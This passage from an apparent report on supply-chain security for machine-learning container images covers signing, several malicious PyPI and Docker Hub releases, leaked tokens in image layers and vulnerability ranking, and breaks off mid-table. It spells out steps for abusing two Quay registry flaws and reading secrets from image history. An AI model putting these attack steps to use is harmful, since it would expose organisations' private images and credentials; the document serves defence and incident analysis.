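Attestations have become common among active Python projects, probably because they take little effort. A project that uses trusted publishing already has the identity that Sigstore needs, and its maintainers have no keys to manage. More than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing by the end of 2025.

None of these rates covers machine learning separately, so they do not show whether the PyPI packages of PyTorch, TensorFlow, Transformers and vLLM have attestations, or how many of the images from these projects and from NVIDIA are signed. Even if a high share of PyPI packages had attestations, these would cover only part of a typical image, because many machine learning files come from elsewhere. PyTorch's build file installs from the project's own download site, and vLLM's installation guide shows how to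 fetch a wheel from GitHub. Santos-Grueiro studied attacks on two machine learning projects. Ultralytics had attestations before it was attacked, while LiteLLM, which connects programs to language models, adopted them only afterwards.

Until someone measures this, users have to look up each file. PyPI (2024) introduced an API that returns the attestations for any file, and Cosign can search a registry for an image's signatures. If the search finds nothing, the file or image may still be harmless, but the user has no evidence of its origin beyond the site it came from.

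The tools that install an image's parts also differ in what they check. apt verifies the distribution's signature by default, so the Ubuntu or Debian packages at the bottom of an image have the best protection. pip compares each download with the hash PyPI lists, which catches a damaged or altered download but not a malicious upload. It did not check attestations when PyPI introduced them. Docker Content Trust was off by default, which helps explain why hardly anyone used it.

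Docker now recommends two replacements, Cosign and Notation, which both store signatures in the registry beside the image. Companies that run clusters also need a separate tool to reject unsigned images. Kyverno can do this for images signed with Cosign, and Ratify and Gatekeeper can together do it for images signed with Notation.

Checking build records is more work than checking signatures. Kubernetes' *One Signed Answer* (2026) explains that a signature on one of the project's own images shows that the image went through the official release process, but not who built it or from what source. To check the build, a user has to know the right builder, signing identity and repository for every project, and few people do this. In October 2026, Kubernetes described a remedy called a verification summary, in which a verifier checks the detailed records once and signs a statement of the result.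 Users then have only one signature to check, but they depend on the verifier's judgement and the safety of its key.

A company that runs machine learning images can sign them itself without waiting for publishers. It can test an image, copy it to its own registry, sign the digest there and set its cluster to run only images with that signature. Attackers who move a tag on Docker Hub or steal a publisher's password then can't reach the cluster directly. The signature proves only that the image passed the company's tests, so malicious code that those tests miss can still run on the cluster.

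## Case reports of malicious releases of machine learning packages

PyPI publishes a release as soon as someone with the right credentials uploads it, and pip installs the newest version by default. An attacker with those credentials can therefore reach thousands of machines before anyone inspects the file. Attackers have published malicious versions of several widely used machine learning packages this way, most often in 2026.

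### Two earlier attacks: torchtriton and Ultralytics

In December 2022, an attacker targeted PyTorch's nightly builds, which are test versions published daily. These builds depended on a package called torchtriton, which existed only on PyTorch's own index, so the attacker registered the same name on PyPI. The install command made pip search both indexes, and pip installed the attacker's copy, which sent private files to an outside server. The copy was available from December 25 to December 30, when PyTorch's maintainers learned of it. They renamed the dependency and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI.

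A lock file containing the hash of the real torchtriton would have made pip reject the malicious copy. Waiting one day before using new releases would not have been enough, because the copy was online for five days.

In December 2024, attackers published four malicious releases of Ultralytics that mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers. They published two through the project's release workflow and two with an old PyPI token. The first was available for about twelve hours, and users discovered it because its files did not match the source code on GitHub. The maintainers did not know that the workflow was still compromised, so the replacement they published through it was also malicious. Users who waited a day before installing new releases would have avoided all four. Revoking the old token would have prevented the last two.

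### LiteLLM and the Trivy compromise, March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python library and server that gives programs a single interface to more than 100 language model services. Its server often holds a company's keys for all of them, which makes it an attractive target.

The attack on LiteLLM began with Aqua Security's scanner, Trivy. *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) reports that an attacker abused one of Trivy's automated GitHub jobs, of a type that can run with the project's privileges when an outsider proposes a change. Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM* reports that Trivy's team contained the attack within about three hours, but that Aqua disclosed on March 22 that the attacker had regained access. On March 23, the same group, known as TeamPCP, took over all 35 version tags of the GitHub component that runs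 KICS, another security scanner.

SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports that LiteLLM's build pipeline automatically installed the compromised Trivy. On March 24, the attackers bypassed LiteLLM's release workflow and uploaded two credential-stealing versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) said only that the company believed Trivy was the source. The evidence is now stronger because PyPI's security team also traced the uploads to a token stolen through Trivy, according to a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026).

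People outside the LiteLLM project reported the malicious releases. Schaumann (2026), in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, alerted a security mailing list the next day and linked to an account by the company FutureSearch. A developer there had found the malicious code after it made a computer run out of memory. LiteLLM says the releases were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* says they were available for about three hours and that LiteLLM is downloaded roughly 3.4 million times a day. LiteLLM told everyone who had installed the package before 16:00 UTC without pinning a version to check their systems. That cutoff was more than five hours after the first upload.

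In August, the security company CloudSEK linked the attack to about 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 build pipelines. These are rough estimates, made after the fact, of who might have been exposed, and Corgea (2026) notes that many of the organisations were probably exposed earlier, through Trivy itself. The figures are therefore a poor measure of how many people installed the malicious LiteLLM package.

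LiteLLM could have prevented the malicious release by pinning Trivy to a version it had already checked, or by running the scanner in a job without access to publishing credentials. Users who had pinned an older version of LiteLLM were safe. LiteLLM's official container image was also unaffected, because its build used pinned dependencies and did not install LiteLLM from PyPI.

### PyTorch Lightning, April 2026

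PyTorch Lightning is a library that organises the code for training PyTorch models. On April 30, 2026, someone published two malicious versions, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3. The project's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), says that the versions contained code consistent with credential theft. As of the advisory's last update, on May 12, the project was still investigating how the attacker had got in.

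Security companies have been more definite about the cause. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* attributes the attack to a compromised publisher account, which the advisory does not confirm. Without a confirmed cause, nobody can say which precaution by the project would have prevented the attack. Replacing long-lived tokens with short-lived credentials might have stopped an attacker who had stolen a token, but would not have stopped one who controlled the release workflow. In that case, even the attestations could have been genuine.

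The malicious code ran with no visible sign when a program imported the library. If someone installed the package while building an image, the code could stay dormant until training began in a container. By then the container might hold cloud credentials that the build machine did not have.

Version 2.6.3 appeared 13 minutes after 2.6.2 and contained the same malicious code, so anyone who upgraded to the newest version after a warning about 2.6.2 would have installed that code. Sonatype interprets 2.6.3 as an attempt to evade detection after 2.6.2 had come under suspicion, but the timing does not settle this. *PyTorch Lightning 2.6.2 / 2.6.3 Compromised on PyPI* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that the security company Socket's automated scanner flagged the releases within 18 minutes of publication, which could have been before or after 2.6.3 appeared.

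The releases were reportedly available for 42 minutes, although the advisory gives no duration. PyPI then quarantined the whole project, so for a time nobody could install the clean versions from PyPI either. NewMaxx told users to reinstall from their own saved copies.

According to the advisory, anyone who installed either version should assume that the environment is compromised, replace every credential it might have exposed, and rebuild from a clean state with version 2.6.1. Downgrading the package alone would not be enough, because an attacker could still use any stolen keys.

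Finding the bad versions with a scanner is harder because PyPI distributes the library under two names, `lightning` and `pytorch-lightning`. Corgea's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* links to a separate record for each name. OSV published the `pytorch-lightning` record on June 29, two months after the attack. Its list of affected versions contains only 2.6.3, although the text above the list names both bad versions. The omission could be a mistake, or the attacker may have uploaded only 2.6.3 under that name. Teams that check old images should search for both names and both versions.

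Users would have avoided the attack if they had locked their dependencies before April 30 or waited a day before using new releases.

### LiteLLM again, October 2026

On November 30, *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier et al., 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, listed recent security incidents, including an attack on LiteLLM and a breach at Lightning AI, the company behind PyTorch Lightning. The LiteLLM item is consistent with a second attack, on October 21, which LiteLLM has documented. The Lightning AI breach remains unconfirmed. The list gives no details of it, and PyTorch Lightning's advisory covers only the April releases. There is no good reason to assume that the breach led to another malicious package.

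*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to May 27, when someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Staff noticed and removed the file but did not revoke the key. On October 10, an attacker used the key to enter the system and copy an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The attacker used this token to get tokens from two engineers, and then made the release system fetch its code from a malicious repository.

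Releases normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish releases and bug fixes more often, so any two engineers could approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, though staff would have been more likely to notice.

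The pipeline then built, signed and published version 1.107.0, which stole credentials. It was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. The container images were available until 14:20, because LiteLLM had to wake the people who had access to its image registry. The affected tags included "latest" and "main-stable". This time, users of the official image were also exposed, unless they had pinned an earlier version or digest.

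Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, though the number of victims is probably smaller because of repeated automated downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models they could reach with stolen Amazon cloud credentials.

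Revoking the key in May would have been the most direct defence. LiteLLM had rebuilt its release pipeline after the March attack, but the new pipeline trusted GitHub accounts that the attacker now controlled. LiteLLM has since replaced its stored image-signing key with short-lived keys. These are harder to steal, but would not stop someone who can use the pipeline to sign a malicious release.

### Attacks that nobody reports

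Someone noticed each of these attacks, so they provide little evidence of how often attacks succeed unnoticed. The March attack on LiteLLM might have lasted much longer if the malicious code had not exhausted a computer's memory. The short durations are misleading for the same reason, since including undiscovered malicious releases would raise the average.

Comparing old releases with their source code can reveal missed attacks. After the March attack, LiteLLM did this for 20 PyPI releases, from 1.81.3 to 1.82.6, and found no malicious code. LiteLLM says the security company Veria Labs independently reviewed the result. This is good evidence that those releases were clean, but few projects publish such audits, and comparisons are harder for packages with compiled code.

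Victims may also fail to connect the theft of a credential with its later use. The attacker used LiteLLM's exposed key more than four months after it became public. A company whose cloud key leaked through a malicious package might see strange activity months later and have no record of what its build machine installed on the day the key leaked.

Even the affected company's first account can be wrong. On October 23, the Korean forum post repeated LiteLLM's initial belief that the attacker had found the GitHub token in the logs of an internet-exposed LiteLLM server. Wang's report, published later that day, says the attacker extracted it from the agent system instead.

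### How a short-lived release stays in images

When PyPI removes a release, it stops new downloads but does not delete copies already downloaded. If a team installs a malicious release while building an image, the package becomes part of a layer. The team may push the image to a registry, and others may build on it. Pinning that image by digest preserves the malicious package.

Rebuilding the image later may not remove the malicious package either, because Docker can reuse the stored layer from an unchanged line such as `pip install lightning` long after PyPI has deleted the malicious version. Uninstalling the package in a new layer leaves its files in the layer below. Overwriting it can miss files that the attacker added, which is why the Korean forum post tells LiteLLM users to delete the malicious files before they reinstall. Discarding the image and building a new one without stored layers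 is safer.

The chance of catching a malicious release depends on how often a team builds. Suppose a team installs the newest versions at regular intervals of length T, and a malicious release is available for a period w that starts at a random time. The chance that at least one build installs it is

P = w / T, up to a maximum of 1.

| Malicious release | Time on PyPI | Weekly builds | Daily builds | Hourly builds |
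|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch Lightning, April 2026 | 42 minutes | 0.4% | 3% | 70% |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 40 minutes to 3 hours | 0.4% to 1.8% | 3% to 13% | 67% to 100% |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes | 1% | 7% | 100% |
| torchtriton, December 2022 | About 5 days | 71% | 100% | 100% |

Frequent builds also replace a bad image sooner. If a malicious release is available for a time w and a team builds once every T, the chance that a build installs it is w / T. If the next build is clean, the team keeps the bad image for a time T, so the average time with a malicious image is (w / T) × T = w, whether the team builds weekly or daily. But malicious code can steal a credential within seconds of starting, so the chance of running it at all matters more than how long it stays. By that measure, a team that rebuilds every hour for security patches takes a much larger risk than one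 that rebuilds every week.

### Locking dependencies, waiting and keeping private copies

The risk in the table comes from installing whatever is newest, and a team can rebuild often without doing that. A hash-locked requirements file lists the exact version of each package and the hash of each acceptable file. This example has a shortened, invented hash:

```text
lightning==2.6.1 --hash=sha256:41c8...
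```

If the requirements file contains any hashes, pip requires one for every package it installs, including indirect dependencies. An hourly build then gets the same Python packages each time. Pinning an exact version would have been enough to avoid the malicious LiteLLM and Lightning releases, but a hash also protects against a different file with the same name and version from another index, as in a torchtriton-style attack.

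A lock file is most vulnerable when someone updates it. If an automated tool had updated a project's lock file while Lightning 2.6.2 was available, it would have recorded the malicious file's hash, and every later build would have required that file. The lock also covers only what pip installs. It would not have stopped LiteLLM's pipeline from running a compromised Trivy, or protected someone who downloaded LiteLLM's image under the tag "latest" in October.

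Updating the lock only to releases that have been public for at least a day would have avoided every malicious release described here except torchtriton. It would also have avoided most of the releases in Santos-Grueiro's replay. Waiting would help even if every user did it, because Socket's scanner, which flagged the Lightning releases, examines packages as they appear. But a scanner can miss well-hidden code, so some attacks will still be discovered only after someone runs them.

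Waiting also leaves known flaws open for longer. On October 15, six days before the malicious LiteLLM release, Woollacott (2026) reported in *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* that users should install LiteLLM's latest security patch immediately. A team that responded by turning on automatic updates would have been at risk on October 21, while one that installed the patch and then locked the version would have avoided both the known flaws and the malicious release, even if it had first waited a day.

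A longer wait is harder to defend. LiteLLM (2026) argues that attackers can now use AI agents to work out from a public patch how to exploit the flaw before users have upgraded. A week's delay would also have missed CISA's three-day deadline for the flaw in Ray. A sensible rule is to wait one to three days by default and make exceptions for serious flaws in software that outsiders can reach. Before making an exception, someone should check that the maintainers announced the fix and that the package matches its source, because attackers can present a malicious release as an urgent patch. Even these checks could fail if an attacker controls the project's GitHub account, as in October.

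LiteLLM's response is to share fixes for the most severe flaws through a private registry before publishing them. This gives customers time to test a patch while the flaw is still secret, but it leaves everyone else vulnerable for longer, and the secrecy ends early if any customer leaks the patch. LiteLLM has a commercial reason to favour this arrangement because it sells to these customers. Its enterprise customers who used a separate private release escaped the October attack, which suggests that keeping that channel apart from the public one was worthwhile.

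A company can also run a private mirror, a server that stores copies of the packages its developers use. Of these measures, only a mirror would have helped while PyPI had quarantined all of Lightning, since a mirror with a copy of 2.6.1 could still supply it. But a mirror that copies any release as soon as a developer requests it will copy malicious ones too, and may keep serving them after PyPI has deleted the originals. The mirror therefore needs its own waiting period, and someone has to remove bad versions when an advisory appears.

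## Case reports of altered images, exposed registries and leaked credentials

Most of the malicious releases of LiteLLM, PyTorch Lightning and Ultralytics reached users through PyPI. An attacker can also tamper with the image itself or break into the registry that stores it, and can then alter any file in the image, not only its Python packages. Several of the best-documented cases involve general software, but machine learning teams use the same registries and base images.

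### Malicious images in Checkmarx's repository

KICS, an open-source scanner from the security company Checkmarx, checks configuration files, such as those that set up cloud servers, for mistakes. On April 22, 2026, an attacker logged in to Docker Hub with Checkmarx's publishing credentials and uploaded malicious KICS images. According to Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks* (2026), the attacker moved five existing tags to these images, including "latest" and "v2.1.20". The attacker also created two tags for a version 2.1.21, for which Docker found no matching release in the source code.

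The malicious program still scanned files as usual, so users had little reason to suspect it. It also encrypted the scan results and sent them to the attacker's server. Such results often include passwords and the names of a company's cloud systems.

The attack resulted from the Trivy compromise in March. Checkmarx (2026) says the attackers used Trivy to get into its GitHub repositories on March 19, and that cached credentials made the April uploads possible. Checkmarx had started replacing exposed credentials in March but evidently missed some. It also believes access gained in March allowed the attackers to publish a malicious plugin for Jenkins, a build tool, on May 9.

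Accounts differ on how long the images were available. *How Docker caught a supply chain attack in 83 minutes*, WeAreDevelopers' summary of a talk by a Cloudflare engineer, puts it at 83 minutes. The SANS Internet Storm Center gives a matching period, from 14:17 to 15:41 UTC. However, Checkmarx's timeline gives that period for a different product, a component for GitHub's build system, and lists the KICS images as available for only 28 minutes, from 12:31 to 12:59. This fits Docker's own account, in which a review began within about half an hour of the upload, so the 83-minute figure probably comes from mixing up the two products.

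Docker was monitoring the repository, and the new image triggered the review. The image's provenance named a source repository created only the day before, so a user who accepted only images built from Checkmarx's own repository would have rejected it. Docker says this kind of attack is much harder against its own hardened images, because it builds them itself and an outside publisher's password is not enough to replace one. That is plausible, but Docker has an interest in promoting its hardened images.

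Twenty-eight minutes may have been long enough for the malicious KICS images to cause a second attack. McCarthy (2026), in *Checkmarx Supply Chain Attack*, reports that an automated updater at Bitwarden, which makes a password manager, downloaded one of them. Attackers then took over Bitwarden's command-line tool on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and 334 downloads followed in 93 minutes. Sophos' *supply chain attacks hit checkmarx and bitwarden developer tools* dates the malicious Bitwarden release to the same day, about nine hours after the KICS images disappeared from Docker Hub. This timing is consistent with McCarthy's explanation but does not prove that the KICS image led to the Bitwarden attack.

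### The XZ backdoor in old Debian images

An image can also inherit a backdoor from a Linux distribution. The XZ backdoor came from a developer using the name Jia Tan, who had spent two years earning trust within the project. Debian, Fedora and openSUSE distributed the altered package before the backdoor was discovered in late March 2024, and images built with that package contain the backdoor.

Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025) reports that 12 Debian images on Docker Hub still contained the backdoor in August 2025. Ten had tags dated March 11, 2024, and two had no tag. Binarly also found about two dozen images that other people had built on them, for a total of more than 35. Eight of these came from a repository for OpenCV, the image-processing library. Four of the derived images had the newest tag available, so not all of them had been replaced by newer versions.

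The true number is probably higher. Docker Hub has no index of which images build on a given base, so Binarly checked a list of repositories compiled by hand and with Google searches. It did not look for images built on the derived images, and it left out Fedora and openSUSE. Layer trees like those Kapelinski and colleagues built could extend the search.

Debian's *Bug#1110476* (2025) contains Binarly's request to remove the images, of which it had found ten by then. Debian's cloud team replied that it did not maintain them and directed Binarly to the people who did. *Security Researchers Find XZ Utils Backdoored Debian Images on Docker Hub* (Rudra, 2025) quotes the answer of Debian developer Tianon Gravi, who described the possible routes of attack as "wafer thin" and the images as extremely old. The images also came from Debian's development versions, which Gravi said nobody should use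 in production even when new.

The danger is small because an attacker needs the backdoor's secret key and network access to a container that runs an SSH server, which few containers do. Binarly accepts that this limits the practical impact, but still objects to leaving a backdoor where anyone can download it.

Gravi's point about development versions is weaker for the two images tagged "trixie". Trixie was a development version in March 2024, but Debian released it as stable version 13 in August 2025. Someone who wants an older copy of Debian 13 could now choose "trixie-20240311" without realising that it predates the release.

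Removing the Debian images would have stopped new builds from using them, but owners of images already built on them would still have had to rebuild. A scanner can help find those images because the backdoor has its own vulnerability record, CVE-2024-3094.

Binarly sells a platform that detects this kind of backdoor, but it published the digest of every affected image, so others can check the finding. In reply, Gravi questioned how dangerous the backdoor was, but not whether it was there.

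### A token in Baseten's build history

Baseten runs AI models for other companies. In 2026, Strix, which makes an AI agent that searches for security flaws, was considering Baseten as a supplier and had the agent examine Baseten's public systems. Schapiro (2026), in *We wanted to use Baseten for inference*, reports that the agent took about 25 minutes to find a working GitHub token with administrator rights to Baseten's main source code.

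The agent looked for Baseten's subdomains and found a registry that ran Harbor, an open-source program for hosting images. One of the registry's projects was public, so the agent could download an image called `baseten-app` without logging in. The image, which dated from March 2023, contained a pair of Amazon cloud keys that no longer worked and the GitHub token, which was still valid in July 2026.

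Anyone with the token could have changed Baseten's product, the files that control its server clusters, and the channel through which developers install its command-line tool. The token also gave access to private repositories, one of which had folders named after customers.

Deleting a secret in a later layer only hides it, as this invented recipe shows:

```dockerfile
FROM python:3.12
COPY token.txt /tmp/token.txt
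RUN ./install.sh
RUN rm /tmp/token.txt
```

Docker stores each layer as an archive, so the COPY line produces an archive with `token.txt` inside. The last line leaves that archive unchanged and adds a new layer containing an empty marker file, `.wh.token.txt`, which hides the token from programs in the running container. But the registry stores each layer separately, so anyone with access to the image can download the COPY layer, unpack it and read the token.

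If one RUN line creates a file and also deletes it, the file never enters a layer. Even this would not have protected Baseten's token, which was in the image's build history. Every image comes with a configuration file that can list the command behind each layer. One of Baseten's build commands included the token's value, so the history did too. Such an entry might look like this, with invented values:

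```json
{
  "created_by": "RUN |1 GITHUB_TOKEN=ghp_7f3a... /bin/sh -c ./install.sh"
}
```

A search of the container's files would miss the entry, but Docker's `history` command can display it in full. Docker's build secrets feature avoids both problems by giving a secret to a single command without recording it in the history. The secret ends up in a layer only if the command saves it to a file. Once an image containing a secret is public, the owner has to revoke the secret, because deleting the image does not affect copies others have already made.

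The only account of the Baseten case comes from Strix, which sells the agent that found the token. Schapiro says that Baseten confirmed the problem as critical, restricted access to the registry project and replaced the token by the next afternoon. These details are specific enough that Baseten could contradict them if they were wrong. Strix could not tell whether anyone else had found the token in the previous three years, which only access records at Baseten and GitHub could show. Large scans have found secrets in many other public images, so the evidence for the general problem does not depend on Strix's account.

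### Flaws in the Quay registry

Baseten's registry exposed images because one project was public, but a flaw in registry software can expose private images as well. Companies can run Quay, Red Hat's registry program, on their own servers. The Hacker News' *Critical Red Hat Quay Flaw Lets Attackers Read and Overwrite* (2026) describes two critical flaws in Quay that Red Hat disclosed in November 2026.

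Quay controls access with tokens, which are signed statements of what a user may do. It accepts a token if the signature comes from a key on its list of trusted keys. CVE-2026-123710, which has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, lets an attacker add a key to that list:

1. The attacker requests an anonymous token from Quay, which signs it with a trusted key. The attacker can choose the token's "audience", the field that names the service it is meant for, and enters the value that Quay's key server expects.
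2. The attacker sends this token to the key server with a request to replace a key. The server checks the signature, the issuer and the audience, but not whether Quay issued the token for replacing keys.
3. Quay adds the attacker's key to the list with no expiry date. The attacker can then sign tokens for any repository.

With those tokens, the attacker can download every private image, including any passwords or model weights inside, and replace images that other systems will run. Quay allows anonymous access by default. Disabling it does not prevent the attack, because anyone with an ordinary account can do the same.

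The planted key keeps working after restarts and password changes, so administrators have to remove unknown keys as well as install the update. They should update first, since an attacker can otherwise add another key. Red Hat recommends blocking outside access to the key server until they can update. The faulty logic has been in Quay since its first public version.

CVE-2026-110697 affects Quay registries that several customers share. Automated systems log in to Quay through "robot accounts", which belong to a customer's namespace. When Quay lists these accounts, it uses a database search in which an underscore matches any single character. If one customer's namespace is `acme-ml`, an attacker could create `acme_ml`, list its robot accounts, and receive working tokens for the `acme-ml` accounts too. The attacker could then read or overwrite that customer's images.

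A Red Hat employee found both flaws, and Red Hat released fixed versions. But on November 12, Red Hat's CVE page for the key-server flaw still listed every Quay package as affected and unfixed, and its notices for the fixed versions did not mention the robot-account flaw. A scanner that relied on these records could therefore misreport whether a copy of Quay was safe.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that a July 2026 break-in changed its public models or datasets. Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers* quotes the company's statement that its container images were "verified clean".

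### Tags, digests and retained images

The table shows how tags, digests and old images helped or hindered in each case.

| Case | Tags | Digests | Retained old images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KICS | The attacker moved five existing tags, including a version number | A digest pinned before the attack still led to the clean image | Docker restored the clean image from March 3, but malicious copies could remain in users' caches |
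| XZ in Debian | Dated tags still lead to backdoored images | Pinning an affected image preserves the backdoor, but published digests help users find it | They kept the backdoor available for more than a year |
| Baseten | No known role | The digest covers the build history, so removing the token from it requires a new digest | An image from 2023 exposed a token that still worked in 2026 |
| Quay | An attacker could move any tag | Pinning prevents substitution but does not keep private images secret | Every stored private image could expose secrets |

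The KICS attack shows that a version number can be as unreliable as "latest". The existing tag "v2.1.20" pointed to a malicious image during the attack, so anyone who had pinned that version number and downloaded it again in those 28 minutes would have received the attacker's program. Checkmarx told customers that the malicious files had not overwritten earlier safe versions, which is true of digests but not of this tag. Docker warned that a clean download would not remove malicious images from caches and mirrors, so users had to delete those separately.

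Pinned digests protect users even from an attacker who controls the whole registry, which the Quay flaws make possible. A company that signs tested images in its own registry should keep the signing key outside that registry, so that such an attacker cannot sign replacement images.

Old images are worth keeping when they allow a quick recovery, as they did for KICS. Most teams need only a few recent versions for this and can delete the rest or move them to an archive that ordinary builds cannot reach. Debian could have moved the backdoored images to such an archive, which would have preserved them for researchers and made accidental use much less likely.

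## How organisations decide what to fix, and what the law requires

The popular images that Kapelinski and colleagues scanned had a median of 885 findings each, counting duplicates. At half an hour per finding, one person would need about 11 weeks to investigate a single image. Teams therefore rank the findings and dismiss many of them without a close look.

### Severity, known attacks and predicted attacks

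Most teams start with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the person scoring a flaw answers eight questions, such as whether an attacker needs a login, and a fixed formula turns the answers into a score. A flaw typically gets 9.8 if an attacker can easily exploit it over a network, without a login or help from a user, and do serious damage. The questions don't cover how likely an attack is, and there are so few of them that thousands of flaws get the same score.

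CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already used, such as the one in Ray. A listing is strong evidence that a flaw is dangerous, but it comes too late to protect the first victims.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is meant to give an earlier warning by estimating the probability that anyone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), its inputs include the flaw's age, the vendor, online mentions and any public attack code. FIRST, the association of security teams behind both EPSS and CVSS, updates the predictions daily but does not release the model or its data. EPSS does not account for the user's own defences or the damage an attack would do.

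Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, tested how well both scores predicted which flaws CISA would add to KEV. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after publication, selected the top 5% by each method, and counted how many of the flaws added to KEV over the next 180 days were in each selection. The last column gives the number that a random 5% would include on average.

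| Flaws published | Selected | Later added to KEV | Caught by CVSS | Caught by EPSS | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 17 to December 31, 2025 | 1,919 of 38,368 | 40 | 5 | 16 | 2 |
| January to March 2026 | 758 of 15,141 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 0.6 |

EPSS did clearly better on the 2025 flaws. Of the 1,919 flaws selected by CVSS score, 1,678 came from a larger group tied at 9.8, from which the researchers chose by publication date. Even the best possible choice from that group would have let CVSS catch only nine. For early 2026, a different choice among tied flaws could have given CVSS anything from one to five, so neither method did clearly better. Both methods missed more than half of the flaws in each period. The test used version 4 of EPSS, which FIRST replaced in June 2026.

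The study excluded 92 of the 2025 flaws because CISA had already added them to the KEV catalogue by day 30. Those 92 make up about 70% of the 2025 flaws that entered the catalogue within seven months. A team that checks KEV every day would learn of them without any prediction, though too late to avoid the first attacks.

### Checking whether the program can reach the flaw

Reachability analysis checks whether a program can ever run the flawed code. A tool maps which functions call which others, then searches for a path from the program's starting point to the flawed function. If it finds no path, the team may dismiss the finding.

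Checking whether a program calls the vulnerable function can shorten a list of reported flaws considerably. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* describes a test on 12 Go projects in which this analysis kept only 31 of 121 reported flaws. Go's vulnerability database names the affected functions, but most other advisories do not list them in machine-readable form. For a flaw in a Python package, someone often has to find the function by hand.

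Machine learning packages add another difficulty because Python code calls compiled C++ code. Alexopoulos and colleagues joined the maps of function calls in a Python package, its dependencies and the compiled libraries below them, so that their tool could follow a call from Python into a copied library.

In Python, however, failing to find a call path to a function is weak evidence that the function never runs. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) compared the results of static analysis with a record of which functions executed in two command-line programs. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, the analysis had judged 123 of 134 functions unreachable, but 113 of those ran. In Sublist3r, which looks up a website's subdomains, 19 of 24 ran. All five security findings that the analysis would have dismissed in asciinema were in functions that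 ran.

The analysis missed calls when a program stored an object and called it later, or entered a Python `with` block, which runs setup and cleanup code automatically. Adding four such missing links in asciinema made 50 more of the executed functions reachable. PyTorch programs do both constantly. A model stores its layers as objects and calls them later, and developers write `with torch.no_grad():` to switch off calculations needed only for training.

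The two programs are not a representative sample. The researchers chose them partly because their tool's map differed from one drawn by hand. They did not run a face-classification program from the same collection because it needed trained models and datasets. The error rate for machine learning code is therefore unknown, but a team should not dismiss a serious finding just because a tool found no path.

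Finding a path from a program to flawed code does not prove that an attack would work. *SCARVA* (2026) gives the example of the database MongoDB, which includes flawed code from the compression library Brotli. MongoDB can reach that code, but its default settings never select it.

### VEX statements and the tools that write them

A supplier who has investigated a flaw can publish a VEX statement, as NVIDIA does for some flaws in its images. The statement gives one of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. This example has invented values:

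```json
{
  "vulnerability": { "name": "CVE-2026-00000" },
  "products": [{ "@id": "pkg:oci/example-server@sha256:7d1a..." }],
  "status": "not_affected",
  "justification": "vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path"
}
```

The justification lets the customer check the supplier's reasoning. For example, a supplier might assume that outsiders cannot write to a certain folder, when the customer has made that folder public.

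Some scanners also write VEX files automatically. In *Vexed by VEX tools*, Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid ran seven such tools on 48 Docker Hub images: 32 picked at random, the eight with the most flaws according to Docker Hub, and eight with none. The tools' totals ranged from 191 to 18,680 flaws, and no flaw appeared in all seven results. The five tools that agreed most had 3.4% of their findings in common.

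The tools' counts of flaws marked "affected" differed widely, though the researchers had expected more agreement on these. On the 32 random images, Trivy marked 7,767 flaws this way and Docker Scout 1,266. Two tools gave no status. The choice of database best explained the differences. The more databases two tools shared, the more their results overlapped, with a correlation of 0.88.

The test measured consistency, not accuracy, and it is weak evidence about statements from suppliers who have studied their own products. A scanner that marks a flaw "affected" because of a version number has only put an ordinary scan result into the VEX format. Before relying on a VEX file, a team should find out whether the status came from a person or a scanner.

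### Ten findings in one serving image

Suppose a company uses a PyTorch container image to run a service that answers questions about pictures from the public. The service loads only the company's own model, in the safetensors format. The ten findings below are invented, but most resemble flaws described earlier.

| Finding | CVSS | In KEV | EPSS | Path found | Supplier's VEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
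| Cache server runs code from network messages | 9.8 | No | 4% | No | None |
| Compression library has a memory error | 9.8 | No | 1% | No | Not affected |
| Disk cache runs code from files in its folder | 9.8 | No | 0.3% | Yes | Not affected |
| Cluster software runs commands from anyone on the network | 9.4 | Yes | 30% | Yes | None |
| Model loader runs code from pickle files | 9.3 | No | 2% | No | None |
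| Image decoder runs code from a crafted picture | 8.8 | Yes | 70% | Yes | None |
| Kernel flaw, matched to header files | 7.8 | Yes | 45% | No | Not affected |
| Model server runs out of memory on some pictures | 7.5 | No | 3% | Yes | Affected |
| Encryption library leaks data | 7.4 | No | 6% | Yes | Fixed |
| Text tool crashes on odd files | 5.5 | No | 0.1% | No | None |

Each method gives the team a different list:

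| Method | Resulting order |
|---|---|
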